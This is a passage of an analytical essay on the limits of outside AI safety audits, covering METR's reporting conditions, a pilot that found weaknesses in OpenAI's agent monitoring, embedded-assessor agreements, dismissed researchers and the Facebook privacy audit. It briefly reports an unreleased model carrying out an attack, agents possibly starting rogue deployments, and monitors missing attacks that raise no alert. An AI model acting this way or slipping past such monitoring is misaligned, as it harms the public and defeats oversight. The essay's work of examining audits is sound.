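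METR names four participants, but a company could withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers would not know if a fifth had dropped out. Such withdrawals can make a set of accurate reports misleading. Suppose ten developers each commission an audit, and the auditor finds serious faults at three. If those three withdraw before publication, the public sees seven accurate, clean reports, which together suggest that the industry has no serious faults.

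When a company had details about itself removed, METR mentioned this only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that this judgment was subjective and that companies removed several interesting supporting details without any note in the report. Readers can't tell where those details were, even if they would have considered them important.

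METR also voluntarily left out some unflattering claims, partly to protect its working relationships with the companies. These claims were weak, and any careful author might have dropped them. But if METR dropped unflattering claims more readily than flattering ones with equally good evidence, the report would be somewhat too favourable even though everything in it was accurate.

METR disclosed these conditions voluntarily, and they don't overturn its central warning that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments. But if METR doesn't criticise a particular company, that isn't reliable evidence that it found nothing to criticise.

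### The summer pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research accepted tighter limits on publication for their summer 2026 pilot, which found weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its agents. According to The Straits Times, the two researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the public summary of METR and Redwood's 61-page report. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions, though they could in some earlier work. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell how much is missing. They could also easily assume that METR and Redwood had checked OpenAI's repairs, but they had not. Both organisations said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

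### Four agreements in November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first "embedded" assessors, outsiders who work inside it. The table combines OpenAI's description of the assessors' work, which Zvi quotes at length, with their own statements.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
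| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected public and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a broader review of monitoring is under discussion | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
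| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI staff use, plus selected tests and many transcripts |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | Researchers inside OpenAI, using Goodfire's own software |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed published terms. The non-profit says it will take no payment, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will list what Transluce requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected the conclusions.

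Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can hear disputes about access and redactions.

Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend, but the logs don't show this and OpenAI won't confirm it. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't tell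 readers that the monitor was off. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the results to improve their models. Zvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company that might become part of OpenAI has a conflict of interest, even if its technical work is excellent.

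Zvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is the central question of an Illinois audit, and four favourable reports would leave it unanswered.

### Reasons for the limits, and the replies

AI companies worry that assessors working inside them could take trade secrets to rivals, according to The Straits Times. Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI says that it must balance deep access with confidentiality and security, and that the field has not yet agreed on norms for such assessments.

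The security concern is reasonable. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026 in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. An assessor that held secrets from several developers would be a more attractive target, and better-funded attackers might succeed.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, which is one of the principles it set out in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay makes sense for a weakness that an attacker could exploit, but without a deadline, a company could postpone bad news until after a release.

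The assessors accept some secrecy but want more access. In October, METR proposed that independent researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, but describes the pilot as a first step and intends to do a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027.

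On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators employee-like access, but critics argue that OpenAI has retreated from that promise. Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company can approve the members of some research teams and choose which staff they speak to. Zvi also thinks OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors fall short of the pledge, but he is glad they exist and considers the assessors credible.

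Protecting trade secrets justifies requiring assessors to use company devices and removing technical details from their reports. It is a much weaker reason for stopping assessors from saying that a company removed something. Rivals would learn almost nothing from a note that OpenAI had cut a paragraph about monitoring, but readers would know where to be cautious.

### The dispute over dismissed staff

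Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The researchers and the company disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired over how he communicated with METR. He says it gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside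 safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In an October 9 statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said an internal investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also referred to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in their public letter, but gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It said it remained committed to bringing in outside assessors, and it signed the four agreements about five weeks later.

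The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI may have found a serious breach that it can't discuss, and the researchers may also be right that they received no proper explanation. The three warned that their dismissal would discourage former colleagues from speaking openly, which could happen under either account. Employees who don't know why the three were dismissed can't be sure which conversations with an assessor are safe. They may then say less in interviews, and an auditor could mistake their silence for a lack of problems.

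### Facebook's clean assessment

An assessment can miss a scandal that the company already knows about, as happened at Facebook. An order that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalised in 2012 required Facebook to hire an outside professional to assess its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC assessed the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to provide reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

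In December 2015, in the middle of that period, The Guardian reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained Facebook users' data through a personality quiz that collected information about the people who took it and their Facebook friends. Facebook asked the firm to delete the data but did not notify the users. In 2018, after the story became a worldwide scandal, Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people might be affected.

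The redacted copy of PwC's assessment that became public in 2018 gives no sign of the episode, so it's unclear whether PwC knew about it. PwC could have reached a favourable conclusion either way, partly because it tested whether Facebook's privacy controls operated as management had described them. Facebook could have a working process for reviewing apps while an app's developer passed data to someone else outside Facebook's systems.

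PwC's conclusion could therefore have been accurate about the listed controls and still have given a false impression of users' privacy. An AI audit can mislead in the same way when its checklist comes from the company's safety framework. If the framework promises that staff will review every alert from a monitor, the auditor can confirm that they reviewed all 500 alerts in a year, but this check would not detect attacks that never triggered an alert.

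### Missing models and old results

A report can accurately describe the models it covers but omit a more dangerous one. Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests work well on two public models but fail on an internal one. Under its agreement, Transluce could publish the good results but not the bad one. The board's committee would receive all the results. The public would see a favourable report, although Transluce could at least explain that it was unable to publish anything about internal models.

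An unreleased research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, so an audit limited to OpenAI's public models could have been correct in every detail and still missed it. An audit summary should therefore include how many internal models the company had, how many the auditor examined, and whether the auditor could verify the company's list.

Reports also go out of date. The OpenAI pilot covered the monitoring system as it stood on or before July 21, but the summary appeared three months later, on October 22. OpenAI had been expanding the system during the review. By the time people read about the weaknesses, some were probably gone, and nobody from the pilot had examined the parts added since.

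A clean annual audit can mislead customers when the developer releases new models between audits. If a developer releases a model every three months, one audited in January will have three successors before the next January. The report is still accurate about the old model, but customers may take it as evidence about the one they are using.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

| Remedy | What it is meant to prevent | Evidence so far |
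|---|---|---|
| Someone else assigns and pays the auditor | Lenient reports to keep a client | A strong experiment in Gujarat, as part of a package |
| Surprise checks of the auditor's work | Careless or invented results | The same experiment |
| Limits on how long an auditor can keep a client | Relationships that become too close | Weak; Gujarat had a limit, but false reports were common |
| Disclosure of the assessor's working conditions | Hidden limits on time, access or publication | Has revealed real limits, but may not remove them |
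| A full report for a regulator or board committee | Redactions that hide serious faults | Mixed; Facebook's assessment went to the FTC |
| Independent evidence instead of management's word | False or incomplete statements by the company | Facebook's case supports it, but it is only one case |
| A legal right of access | Companies that dictate terms | Untested for routine AI audits |
| An expiry date for each report | Reliance on old results | None yet |

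The first two remedies have the best evidence because Duflo and colleagues compared similar groups and checked the auditors' readings independently. An AI regulator should probably adopt both, since the experiment doesn't show that either works alone. The regulator would also need a rule for cases where every assessor able to examine a developer has a conflict of interest. Perhaps it could send a government team instead.

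Disclosure takes fewer resources and could start at once. Several assessors already use AEF-1, a standard from the industry group AI Evaluator Forum that asks evaluators to describe their working conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio used the standard to disclose that it received only four business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release, although OpenAI had agreed to five. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Readers can now give SecureBio's results less weight, but the disclosure came too late to get SecureBio more testing time.

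Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and called for laws that require outside evaluations and specify their extent. A legal right of access would help with silent exits and short deadlines, because the assessor would no longer need the company's goodwill. It would not guarantee a good audit, however. Facebook's assessment was compulsory and the FTC received the result, but the assessment did not reveal the Cambridge Analytica problem.

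The FTC changed the terms of Facebook's assessments in 2019, when it also fined the company $5 billion. Under the new order, the assessor must gather and test its own evidence instead of relying primarily on management's statements, and the FTC can approve or remove the assessor. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be letting the auditor choose which records to inspect.

Auditors could try putting expiry dates on their reports without waiting for experimental evidence, because adding a date takes little effort. An auditor could name the exact model versions and safeguards that a report covers and say that its conclusions lapse after 12 months or after a major change, whichever comes first. The auditor would have to define "major" in advance, for example as a new training run, access to new tools or the removal of a monitor. Otherwise the company could decide that none of its changes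 counted.
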